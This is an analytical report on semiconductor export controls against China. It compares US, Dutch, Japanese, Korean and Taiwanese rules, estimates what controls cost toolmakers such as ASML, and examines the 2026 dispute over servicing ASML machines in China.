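| EUV | Licence; denial presumed for advanced factories | Licence, case by case | Licence for related machines, such as EUV coater/developers | International lists; no maker | Own list; no maker |
| Immersion DUV | Licence; older models mainly for advanced factories | Licence; older models since September 2024 | Licence since July 2023 | International lists; no maker | Permit for mainland China; no maker |
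| Etching and deposition | Longest list | Deposition and cleaning; no etching entry in the chip-equipment regulation | Fourteen of the original 23 items | Mainly international lists | Permit for mainland China |
| Components | Parts for listed machines, and listed goods for Chinese toolmakers | Specially designed parts for listed machines | Narrower than the US rule | Mainly international lists | Parts on its own list |
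| Servicing | Limits on American staff and companies, parts and software | Licence for specially designed parts, software and technology | Licence for controlled technology; no general ban | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |
| HBM | Licence; denial presumed for Chinese companies | No specific control | No specific control | No specific control; US rule reaches Korean makers | No specific control |
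| Finished AI chips | Licence above performance thresholds | No comparable control | No comparable control | No comparable control | Permit for restricted buyers; US rule reaches TSMC |
| Named Chinese buyers | Entity List, with 16 entries under special rules | No list of Chinese chipmakers | End-user list concerned mainly with weapons | No comparable list of chipmakers | Huawei, SMIC and others since June 2025 |

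Many of the gaps are harmless because the country doesn't sell the product in question. A Dutch control on HBM, for example, would stop no sales. South Korea's gap is more serious, since its two memory companies make most of the world's HBM. Only the American rule restricts them, so if Washington relaxed it, no Korean rule would take its place.

The components row shows a difference between the Dutch and American rules that does not appear in the machine lists. The Dutch regulation covers a part only if it was specially designed for a listed machine. It therefore doesn't cover a general-purpose pump or valve sold to a Chinese toolmaker, but an American-made one may need a licence under the US rule on toolmakers.

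The rules on servicing also differ. In answers to parliamentary questions, Dutch trade minister Reinette Klever explained that the licence requirement covers the parts, software and technology that engineers need for maintenance (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). The American rules also restrict the engineers themselves, if they are American. Engineers can do little for a complex machine without parts or software, so how much servicing continues depends mostly on Dutch licensing decisions.

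### How long the allies took

The delays below run between the dates on which the rules took effect.

| American rule | Japanese counterpart | Dutch counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First equipment controls, 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023: 9.5 months later | 1 September 2023: 10.8 months later |
| Older immersion DUV, 17 November 2023 | 23 July 2023: 3.8 months earlier | 7 September 2024: 9.7 months later |
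| More equipment, 2 December 2024 | Late May 2025: about 6 months later, with only partial overlap | 1 April 2025: 3.9 months later |

The Dutch delay shrank from almost eleven months to four. That suggests closer coordination, but amending an existing regulation may also have been easier than writing the first one. The Dutch government published the last set of changes on 15 January 2025, six weeks after the American rule, and gave companies until April to prepare.

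In lithography, the United States was less of a leader than it appears in the first row. Its 2022 list contained no lithography machines, although its controls on use and on American staff could affect work with them. Japan and the Netherlands had already listed advanced immersion machines when Washington did so in November 2023. Laurens Dassen, the member of parliament who put the questions to Klever, said the Dutch had stopped licensing EUV for China under American pressure while American companies could still sell advanced etching machines there. He said Washington restricted those machines only after Dutch companies demanded equal treatment. Klever neither confirmed nor denied this, citing the confidentiality of talks with foreign partners.

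### Two principles of licensing

American equipment rules set a presumption of denial for export licenses to supply advanced chip factories in a specified group of countries, while Dutch rules name no country. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) called the first regulation country-neutral, and Schreinemacher's *China* (2023) told parliament that she was discussing the measures with other countries, including China.

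The Dutch government says this neutrality comes from EU law. In May 2026 trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that the main legal framework for Dutch controls is the EU regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. He argued that policy must therefore be neutral between countries, that officials must judge each application on its merits, and that an export control isn't an export ban. Member states still decide on licences themselves, and Dutch officials weigh the destination among other factors, so they can refuse a machine to a factory in Shanghai and approve the same machine for one in Taiwan.

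Dutch and American rules differ in law, but both give officials a lot of discretion. A Dutch minister could reject every Chinese application, one at a time, without changing the regulation. An American official can approve an application despite a presumption of denial, and the United States has moved towards the Dutch principle on H200 chips for China, which it now decides on case by case.

The principle matters most when Washington asks for a commitment. The Netherlands can add a machine to its control list fairly easily, as it did three times between 2023 and 2025. A commitment to refuse all sales to China would be harder to reconcile with the law as Sjoerdsma describes it, and would explicitly single out China. This is probably why the countries' control lists have become more alike while their licensing policies have not.

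American advocates of tighter rules sometimes fail to distinguish licensing policy from the lists of controlled equipment. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) argues for the MATCH Act on the grounds that Dutch and Japanese companies don't face the same restrictions as American ones. That fairly describes licensing policy but ignores how much the equipment lists now overlap. The primer is also wrong to say that American controls let allies buy American chipmaking technology and resell it to China, because a machine made in the United States stays under American jurisdiction wherever it goes.

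### Licences and enforcement

None of these texts records how many machines governments approved for export. The Dutch government expected 24 applications when the first regulation took effect and 20 a year afterwards. For the older immersion machines, it expected another nine at first and five a year afterwards. These forecasts cover all destinations and don't separate China from Taiwan or the United States. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, far more than the combined forecast of 25 applications a year, so unless the forecasts were badly wrong, one licence must often cover several machines.

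The conditions attached to a licence can matter as much as the approval. Two governments could approve the same number of sales, but one could require regular checks on the factory while the other accepted the buyer's written assurance. Dutch officials may limit a licence or withdraw it later, including on foreign policy grounds, and the regulation doesn't require them to publish their reasons.

Enforcement is even harder to judge from the rules, which don't show how many inspectors a government has, how often it checks where a machine ends up, or whether it punishes companies that lie, as Toshiba Machine did.

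## What the companies earn from China and what controls cost them

In the two-country example, each country lost 10 by restricting its sales to China. For a real company, the cost is the sales it loses in China because of the controls, minus any sales it makes to other customers instead. Company accounts show only actual sales, so any figure for the cost relies on an estimate of what the company would have sold without controls.

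### What the toolmakers sell to China

The five largest makers of chipmaking equipment sold $38 billion of products and services in China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Those sales were up 66 percent from 2022 and made up 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. The committee got its data from the companies. Its *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) gives China's share of 2024 revenue as 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, 42 percent at Lam Research, 41 percent at KLA, and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials.

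In the two years after the American controls began, China's share of the five companies' sales rose both because sales to China grew quickly and because other customers bought less. The committee's percentages imply that the companies' sales outside China fell from about $68 billion to about $59 billion.

State-owned companies accounted for all of the growth in equipment purchases inside China. Their purchases rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, while purchases by all other buyers there, including foreign-owned factories, fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion.

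Four of the five toolmakers earned 45 percent of their Chinese revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies that were on an American restricted list by the time the committee reported. Some of those companies were not yet restricted when they bought the machines. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three of the five restricted companies that were top customers of every toolmaker, were added to the lists only in December 2024. The committee wants a much wider ban on equipment sales, but its figure for ASML matches ASML's own accounts.

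China's share has fallen since then. It was 34 percent at Tokyo Electron in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), and ASML expects about 20 percent for 2026. Nvidia wrote down its stock of H20 chips when Washington halted their sale in 2025, and it now earns very little in China. Its sales of H200 chips there came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or at most about $900 million, in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

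China's share of revenue is a less reliable guide to what controls cost TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. A factory in China may put their chips into phones or servers sold in other countries, and a Chinese company may order chips through a subsidiary with a foreign billing address. Samsung and SK Hynix also own factories in China, which would lose value without new machines even if they exported every chip they made.

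National export statistics have a similar problem. American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers have subsidiaries that build machines in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, so an American company's machine can appear in customs data as a Malaysian export. The Japanese equipment makers' association forecasts that sales of machines made in Japan will rise 26 percent to ¥6.55 trillion in fiscal 2026, mainly because of AI servers and memory, according to TrendForce. Japan's equipment industry is therefore growing quickly while its largest company becomes less dependent on China.

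### Why China's share of ASML's sales is falling

ASML (2025) reports total sales to China of €9.5 billion in 2025, or 29 percent of its revenue. About €8.1 billion of that came from machines and roughly €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of revenue at 33 percent, and a Dutch member of parliament used the same figure in a question to ministers, but it is China's share of machine sales only. Applying it to all of ASML's revenue would overstate sales to China as €10.8 billion.

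ASML counts each sale by the location of the customer's factory, so billing addresses don't distort its China figures. However, those figures include sales to foreign-owned factories in China.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €27.6bn | €28.3bn | €32.7bn | €44–45bn |
| Sales to China | €7.3bn | €10.2bn | €9.5bn | about €8.9bn |
| China's share | 26% | 36% | 29% | about 20% |
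| Sales to Taiwan | €8.1bn | €4.4bn | €8.3bn | |
| Sales to South Korea | €6.9bn | €6.4bn | €8.2bn | |

The 2026 column combines ASML's forecast that China will account for about 20 percent of sales with the €44.5 billion total in 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). If sales to China stayed at €9.5 billion this year, China's share would still drop from 29 to 21 percent. Growth elsewhere therefore explains nearly eight of the nine percentage points, and lower sales to China explain only about one. Because the forecast is rounded, sales to China may hardly be falling at all.

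Most of ASML's growth outside China comes from AI. ASML expects EUV sales to rise by more than 45 percent in 2026, and revenue from servicing and upgrades by about 50 percent. Together, these would add more than €9 billion to its 2025 revenue, out of a total expected increase of about €12 billion. China can't buy EUV machines, so each additional sale reduces China's share of ASML's revenue.

In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's sales to China would fall significantly in 2026, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026, and TrendForce reported that the finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected about 20 percent of them to come from China. That would have been €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, or 18 to 29 percent less than in 2025. ASML has since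 raised its forecast for total sales but kept China's share at 20 percent, so its implied forecast for sales to China has risen by €1 billion to €2 billion. It also underestimated China's share in 2025, predicting in July that it would be around 25 percent.

Controls explain little of the change between 2025 and 2026, since the Dutch rules have barely changed since April 2025. Their main effect is to prevent sales. ASML earned €11.6 billion from EUV machines in 2025, none of it from China. If ASML had been allowed to sell them there, Chinese factories would surely have bought some, but the accounts don't show how many, or whether ASML could have built those machines without making other customers wait.

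### Stockpiling or ordinary demand

Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy machines before the rules tightened. The House committee concluded that they appeared to be stockpiling lithography machines just below the control threshold. China bought 70 percent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to committee findings reported by the Taipei Times (2025). That is about 90 of 129 machines, which would have cost €6.8 billion at the average price of €75 million. This is roughly three-quarters of what China spent on ASML machines that year, though Chinese buyers may have chosen cheaper models.

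Dassen has dismissed the idea of stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. Caixin Global attributes the surge to a backlog of machines that Chinese factories had ordered when ASML could not keep up with demand and received once it had spare capacity. Taiwan's purchases fell by almost half in 2024, which is consistent with this explanation.

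Either explanation would produce a temporary rise in sales followed by a slump, and the quarterly figures look like that. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts China's share of ASML's machine sales at 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 36 percent in the fourth. China's share then dropped to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while South Korea's reached 45 percent, according to the investor site Value the Markets (2026). A single quarter can mislead, however, because the machines are so expensive that a few large orders from South Korean memory makers change other countries' shares.

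Chinese sales are forecast at about €8.9 billion for the full year, still well above their 2023 level, so this doesn't look like a slump. Buying ahead probably explains part of the 2024 peak, but unless the stockpiling has continued, most of what China buys now must be for factories it is building or running. The MATCH Act gives Chinese buyers a new reason to buy early. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Fouquet has a simpler explanation: China keeps building chip factories, and they should support demand in 2027 and beyond.

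### What happened to American suppliers

Economists can estimate what a company would have sold without controls by comparing it with similar companies that the controls did not affect. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this for American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its restricted lists. Two of its four authors work for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and two for the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study without endorsing its conclusions.

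One study estimated the cost of export controls from suppliers' share prices. It found 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a customer of one or more of 156 American suppliers. It estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then compared the predicted return with the actual one from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. On average, the shares did 2.5 percent worse than predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier. Multiplying by 156 gives a total of about $130 billion.

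The $130 billion is a rough figure, though opponents of the controls often quote it, as CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* does. A loss of $857 million at 2.5 percent means the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few giant companies must account for much of the total. One Chinese customer probably matters less to a giant than to a small supplier, and if the giants lost less than 2.5 percent, the total is too high. A fall in share price also reflects investors' forecasts of what a company will earn over many years, including their fears of further controls, and those forecasts may be wrong.

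The company accounts are more solid evidence. Crosignani and colleagues compared 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a customer's listing. Revenue at the affected companies fell by 8.6 percent relative to the others, and employment by 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment in buildings and equipment did not change significantly. The method is slightly biased towards finding harm because it excludes 17 cases in which a supplier's shares reacted more to a later listing than to the first. Including them gave similar but less precise results.

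The economists also found from confidential loan records that large American banks cut their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and gave them less time to repay. Credit lines stayed the same.

The suppliers stopped selling to the listed Chinese companies, as Washington intended, but they also dropped some unlisted Chinese customers and took on fewer new ones. They may have worried that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on, or that BIS would list that buyer next. Three years later, they had not found a significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

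Toolmakers' sales to China, by contrast, rose by 66 percent in two years. The study's percentages don't apply to ASML or Lam Research, because most of the listed companies it covered made telecoms, transport or electronic equipment, and the accounts it used end in 2022, just as the country-wide rules on chipmaking equipment arrived. Toolmakers could also turn to unrestricted buyers. The House committee suspects Lam did this in 2023 and 2024, when some of its sales may have shifted from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones.

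### Who gained from the American controls

Crosignani and colleagues also examined 6,372 companies that supply Chinese firms, 600 of which had a customer on the American lists. When BIS listed a Chinese company, the revenue of its non-American suppliers rose, more clearly for those in countries allied with the United States. Their profits rose too, but not by a statistically significant amount. The study gives ASML as an example.

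This is backfill measured across many industries, and the House committee found the same pattern among the toolmakers. ASML and Tokyo Electron greatly increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on their American competitors, although partial data for early 2025 show a slight decrease. The toolmaker figures are weaker evidence of backfill, because Chinese buyers were spending more on machines from all suppliers at the time and ASML does not compete directly with the three American companies in most products.

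CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, accepts that controls cost American companies sales. It argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, so controls should cut China off from both American and foreign suppliers. If allied companies took the lost sales, the study's results can support having allies adopt the same rules as easily as they can support repealing the controls.

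Allied agreement would not solve the whole problem, because the listed Chinese companies also found new suppliers at home and ended up with about as many suppliers in total as before. CEPA cites another study, which found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology companies to produce more high-quality innovations. The earlier controls were much narrower than the ones in force since 2022, and most of the goods they covered are easier to copy than an EUV machine.

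### What it would cost to lose China altogether

Industry groups worry more about future losses than past ones. Their models usually start with lost sales and estimate the effect on profits and research spending. A simple version can be calculated from ASML's 2025 accounts. If ASML lost all €9.5 billion of its Chinese sales, and those sales earned its average gross margin of 52.8 percent, it would lose €5.0 billion of gross profit, equal to 44 percent of its operating income for the year. If it kept spending 14 percent of its revenue on research, its €4.7 billion research budget would shrink by about €1.4 billion.

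The calculation assumes that ASML would find no other buyers. That might have been close to the truth in 2024, when Chinese factories took most of its immersion machines, but it is much less plausible now. ASML (2026) plans to increase its capacity of about 130 immersion machines a year by 30 percent in 2027, and is looking into adding another 30 percent in 2028. Some of those machines are probably meant for China, but a company short of capacity can sell many of them elsewhere. ASML expects its sales to grow by more in 2026 alone than its entire Chinese business. In late 2024 it hoped to reach sales of €44 billion to €60 billion by 2030, and it now expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early.

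ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, once made the same argument, saying that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build their factories elsewhere and ASML's prospects for 2030 would not change much. Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, said that customers who chose not to invest in China would invest in another country instead. The House committee quotes both men to argue that the toolmakers don't need the Chinese market. But executives have reason to reassure investors, and to stress the losses when they talk to governments about new controls.

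A company doesn't have to cut research in proportion to its sales, either. The American suppliers in the New York Fed study cut jobs but not investment in buildings and equipment. Research budgets may be different, but the model uses a fixed percentage of sales for convenience, and economists haven't observed companies keeping to one after export controls.

Models also differ on what Chinese buyers would do if there were no controls. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that controls have accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency. He writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors to ASML, according to Zhang. On this view, companies permanently lose Chinese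 customers because of controls, including customers who would otherwise have stayed.

The House committee replies that China decided to replace foreign machines long before the controls. Its 2015 plan already aimed for a domestic immersion machine by 2025, and the government's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came before the equipment controls of October 2022. Even the earlier growth may have been a response to American pressure, because Washington had already restricted Huawei in 2019. If Chinese factories are going to switch as soon as they can anyway, a ban costs ASML only the declining sales it would have made until then.

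Companies can also lose money from export controls without their country losing overall. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) in which comprehensive restrictions on chips could leave the country imposing them better off, even before counting any military benefit.

### Does dependence on China predict a government's position?

The United States had much stricter export controls in 2024 than the Netherlands or Japan, even though large toolmakers in all three countries earned similar shares of their sales from China. Those shares were 36 to 42 percent at the American companies, 36 percent at ASML and 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, so revenue shares alone don't explain the difference in policy.

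The size of each country's economy explains more. ASML's Chinese sales in 2024 equaled almost 1 percent of Dutch GDP. The Chinese sales of all five toolmakers together, including the Dutch and Japanese ones, equaled little more than 0.1 percent of American GDP. An American president therefore risks less by restricting Lam Research's sales than a Dutch prime minister does by restricting ASML's.

Over time, however, governments have been stricter when companies had more Chinese revenue to lose. The Dutch government extended its licensing to older immersion machines in September 2024, the year China's share of ASML's sales peaked. In 2026 that share is much lower, and the government opposes the MATCH Act. Washington has meanwhile loosened its rules for Nvidia's H200, which brings in almost no revenue from China, while keeping strict rules for companies that earned around two-fifths of their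 revenue there.

Washington's demands have also changed. In 2024 the Dutch were extending their own licensing system, whereas the MATCH Act would threaten them with American jurisdiction. In his answers to the Dutch lower house in May 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma objected first to that threat. He added that broad controls could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position, a message that he, the prime minister and the foreign minister had also delivered during a royal visit to the United States. He also said that national security is decisive in export control, but this is weak evidence, since ministers say so whether or not it is true.

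Three governments are too few for a statistical test. Dependence on China probably affects how hard a government bargains and which products it tries to protect. It does not reliably predict whether the government will restrict sales at all, since the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed controls on companies that were earning more from China every year.

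## The dispute over servicing ASML machines in China

Servicing and upgrades brought in about €1.4 billion of ASML's €9.5 billion in sales in China in 2025. This work matters more to Washington than its small share of sales suggests, because a ban on new sales does not affect the machines Chinese factories already have. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that these factories have more than 300 DUV machines and that Chinese chipmakers spent over $13 billion on such machines between 2024 and early 2026. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

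### What servicing involves

An immersion DUV machine shines laser light through a patterned mask and a large lens onto a silicon wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure, tens of thousands of times an hour. For advanced chips, each pattern has to land within a nanometre or two of the one beneath it. Heat, dirt and worn parts gradually push the patterns out of alignment. Engineers print test patterns, measure the error, and adjust the lens and the moving stages to correct it.

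The laser wears out fastest. It makes light by sending electric discharges through a gas that contains fluorine. This uses up the gas and erodes the electrodes, so engineers refill the gas and eventually replace the worn parts. According to ChinaTalk, the lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. The light also slowly damages the optics. Engineers can replace some of the smaller optical parts on site, but the main lens, made by Zeiss in Germany, is much harder to repair or replace.

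Software updates fix faults, improve the corrections, and can also make a machine faster. Dolphin Research's notes on an ASML investor call, *ASML (Trans)* (2026), describe upgrades that often need only a software switch and a certification. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories because every hour a machine stands idle costs the factory money.

Without servicing, a machine usually deteriorates gradually, breaking down more often and printing patterns that are further out of alignment. Misalignment ruins advanced chips first, because making them without EUV takes repeated exposures that must line up exactly. The same machine might keep printing simple chips for years. People who disagree about how long machines would last without ASML sometimes have different chips in mind.

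### From American engineers to Dutch spare parts

The first American limit on servicing, issued in October 2022, required Americans and American companies to get permission before servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. ASML told its American staff to stop working for Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans employed by companies based in the United States or in close allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, but it did not exempt American companies themselves. ASML could therefore keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, even with American staff, as long as the job didn't require controlled American parts or technology.

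In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said publicly that Washington was asking allies to stop servicing some machines in China. The Dutch government had already withdrawn part of a licence for two DUV models bound for China in late 2023, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). When the government took over the licensing of older immersion machines in September 2024, it also gained control over their specially designed parts and software. That gave Dutch officials a way to limit the servicing of many more machines, but they didn't announce which factories they would refuse.

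That November, a member of parliament asked trade minister Reinette Klever about American pressure. Klever told the Tweede Kamer that each country decides on its own controls, and that ASML also has to follow American rules because it has sites in the United States. She saw no reason to use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows the EU to retaliate against economic pressure.

Dutch law requires licences for specially designed parts, software, technology and speed upgrades, but it still contains no general ban on servicing. An engineer already in Shanghai with the necessary tools, manuals and ordinary parts may not need a new licence. Startmag reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, told parliament that the MATCH Act could stop companies from maintaining machines they have already delivered. His objection suggests that the Dutch government is not already refusing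 most of this work.

American law directly affects some of ASML's engineers in China. ChinaTalk found an ASML job advertisement that said the job involved technology controlled under US export rules and that candidates had to be legally allowed to use it.

By May 2026 the US government was pressing for tighter limits on maintenance, while the Dutch government wanted to keep judging each licence separately, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). In June the dispute turned to a machine ASML had never been allowed to sell to China.

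### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Bloomberg reported this, citing people familiar with the talks, and Gore-Langton summarises its report. Unnamed senior officials also accused ASML of acting in bad faith, pointing to exports of EUV-related equipment. ASML replied that it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

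The public evidence favours ASML. The Commerce Department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof, and the officials said their information was too sensitive to share. They may have evidence they can't publish, but American officials have voiced the same suspicion before without producing any evidence.

ASML also argues that nobody could move or run such a machine unnoticed. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. One could in theory reach China without ASML shipping it, for example if a customer elsewhere resold it. But ASML makes only a few dozen a year and has engineers at the factories that use them, so it would probably notice if one went missing.

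This defence assumes that an EUV machine can't run for long without ASML. But in November ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that DUV machines in China would keep running if his engineers left. Both claims can be true, because Chinese engineers have years of experience with hundreds of DUV machines but, if ASML is right, no EUV machine in China to practise on. Still, each claim helps ASML's case in the argument where it was made.

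Within a week after ASML denied the allegation, Sjoerdsma was in Washington to discuss the MATCH Act, and he left mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), citing the Dutch outlet NU.nl, reported that in August the United States was preparing to press the Dutch for a near-total ban on equipment sales to China.

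### What a ban would cost ASML

According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. This is the most widely repeated estimate.

A loss of 14 to 15 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. That is more than three times what ASML earned from all servicing and upgrades in China, so lost servicing and upgrade revenue alone can't account for it. AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, a news aggregator's summary, attributes the same percentages to Bank of America, but for a full ban on immersion sales to China as well as on servicing. That estimate doesn't count any sales ASML could make elsewhere.

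The figures are almost certainly Bank of America's, for a much broader ban than the one IO+ describes. ASML's own statements also support this. In its prepared remarks to investors in April, ASML (2026) gave no estimate of the loss and said only that its forecast range allowed for the possible outcomes of talks on export controls. Dolphin Research's notes on the questions that followed contain no estimate, and neither does ASML's October results interview, published as *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

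Dassen's actual remarks in April were milder. According to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters, he said that new controls could push 2026 revenue to the low end of the forecast, and that other customers might take the machines China could no longer buy. The low end was then €36 billion, about 5 percent below the middle of the range.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Effect on ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, earlier note | Limits on servicing certain Chinese customers | Sales down 1 to 3 percent |
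| Bank of America, on the MATCH Act | No immersion sales or servicing in China, no replacement sales | Revenue down 14 to 15 percent, operating income down 16 to 17 percent |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | The MATCH Act becomes law | Revenue 10 percent lower than projected, earnings per share about 12 percent lower |

JPMorgan's analysts also gave a worst case in which ASML loses up to half of its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines, according to *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026).

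If ASML lost only its servicing business in China, it would lose at most the €1.4 billion that, according to its accounts, it earned there from servicing and upgrades in 2025. That was 4.3 percent of its revenue that year and would be about 3 percent of the revenue it expects for 2026. The loss would be smaller if ASML could keep servicing factories that make older chips.

ASML would find income from servicing machines in China harder to replace than income from selling them there. When its machines are in short supply, it can sell one meant for Shanghai to a customer in South Korea. If it stopped servicing a machine already in Shanghai, it would lose that income, although it could send the engineers and parts to other customers.

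Fouquet's larger worry is that his customers would learn to manage without ASML. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) describes him making his case at a forum in November, in front of US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg. The article argues that if ASML left, the company would lose steady income and knowledge of how its machines are used, and Chinese factories would build up repair skills that they would keep even if the policy changed. Supporters of a ban might answer that this knowledge has not stopped SMIC from using ASML's machines to make AI chips for Huawei.

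### The American toolmakers' complaint

US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so, including at factories known to make advanced chips. The American companies say this is unfair because they accepted the restrictions early, on the understanding that US allies would follow, but foreign companies have kept the work.

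ChinaTalk adds that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income. That is far too high for ASML, which earned 25 percent of its 2025 revenue, or €8.2 billion, from servicing and upgrades worldwide. ChinaTalk may have mistaken the worldwide share for the Chinese one.

The complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron, a direct competitor of Lam and Applied Materials, than against ASML. A Chinese factory that can't get Lam's engineers has a good reason to buy its next etching machine from a company that still sends engineers. ASML's service contracts take little business from American companies directly, though they help the factories that buy from Tokyo Electron stay open.

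Washington could also put the companies on an equal footing by letting the Americans back in, so fairness alone doesn't justify barring everyone. The case for barring everyone depends on whether it would hold back Chinese production.

### Would advanced production stop?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the most advanced Chinese factories could not operate their foreign tools for more than a year without servicing. IO+ gives a period of 12 to 18 months for a less drastic effect, a fall in yields (the share of chips that work). Neither source explains the basis for its estimate. AllMind's *Can the MATCH Act trap China’s semiconductor ambitions?* reports that the research firm Bernstein expects a freeze on maintenance to cap China's advanced capacity. A cap would prevent expansion but allow current production to continue.

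China does not yet have a good replacement for ASML's machines. Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) describes Chinese immersion machines as prototypes, including one that the Huawei-linked company SiCarrier is testing at SMIC. It argues that a servicing ban matters more than a ban on new sales because chipmaking tools degrade rapidly. The user-uploaded article on 凤凰网 claims instead that SMEE's immersion machine went into mass production in 2026. It gives no evidence, and Chinese chipmakers would be unlikely to keep buying so many of ASML's machines if they had an equally good one at home.

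Engineers are probably the easier thing to replace. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China directly, and the industry also uses local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these people to stay and do the same work for Chinese employers at higher pay. They already know the routine work, though they would lose access to ASML's new software and technical advice. For some jobs, ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere.

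Parts are a bigger problem, and much depends on the details of a ban. Cymer is based in California, so lasers it builds there already fall under American jurisdiction. Gigaphoton makes its lasers in Japan, and ChinaTalk finds the MATCH Act too vague to tell whether the company could still deliver them. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, could replace some light sources, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. Replacing a Zeiss lens would be much harder. A factory could also strip some of its machines for parts to repair the rest.

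There are more than 300 machines in China, so the speed of this decline matters a great deal. If factories had to take a tenth of their machines out of use each year, about 220 of 300 would still be running after three years, which would be a nuisance for Chinese chipmaking. If they lost half each year, fewer than 40 would be left, which would be a disaster. The public estimates are too vague to rule out either outcome. China could also save its best parts and engineers for the machines that make AI chips and let factories making cheaper chips bear more of the loss.

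The American withdrawal gives some idea of what happens when a foreign company's engineers leave. Advanced Chinese factories have operated under the American servicing restrictions since October 2022, and SMIC still makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips. This counts against predictions of a quick collapse, but it is only a partial test because the factories could turn to Tokyo Electron and Chinese suppliers for etching and deposition, and ASML kept servicing their lithography machines.

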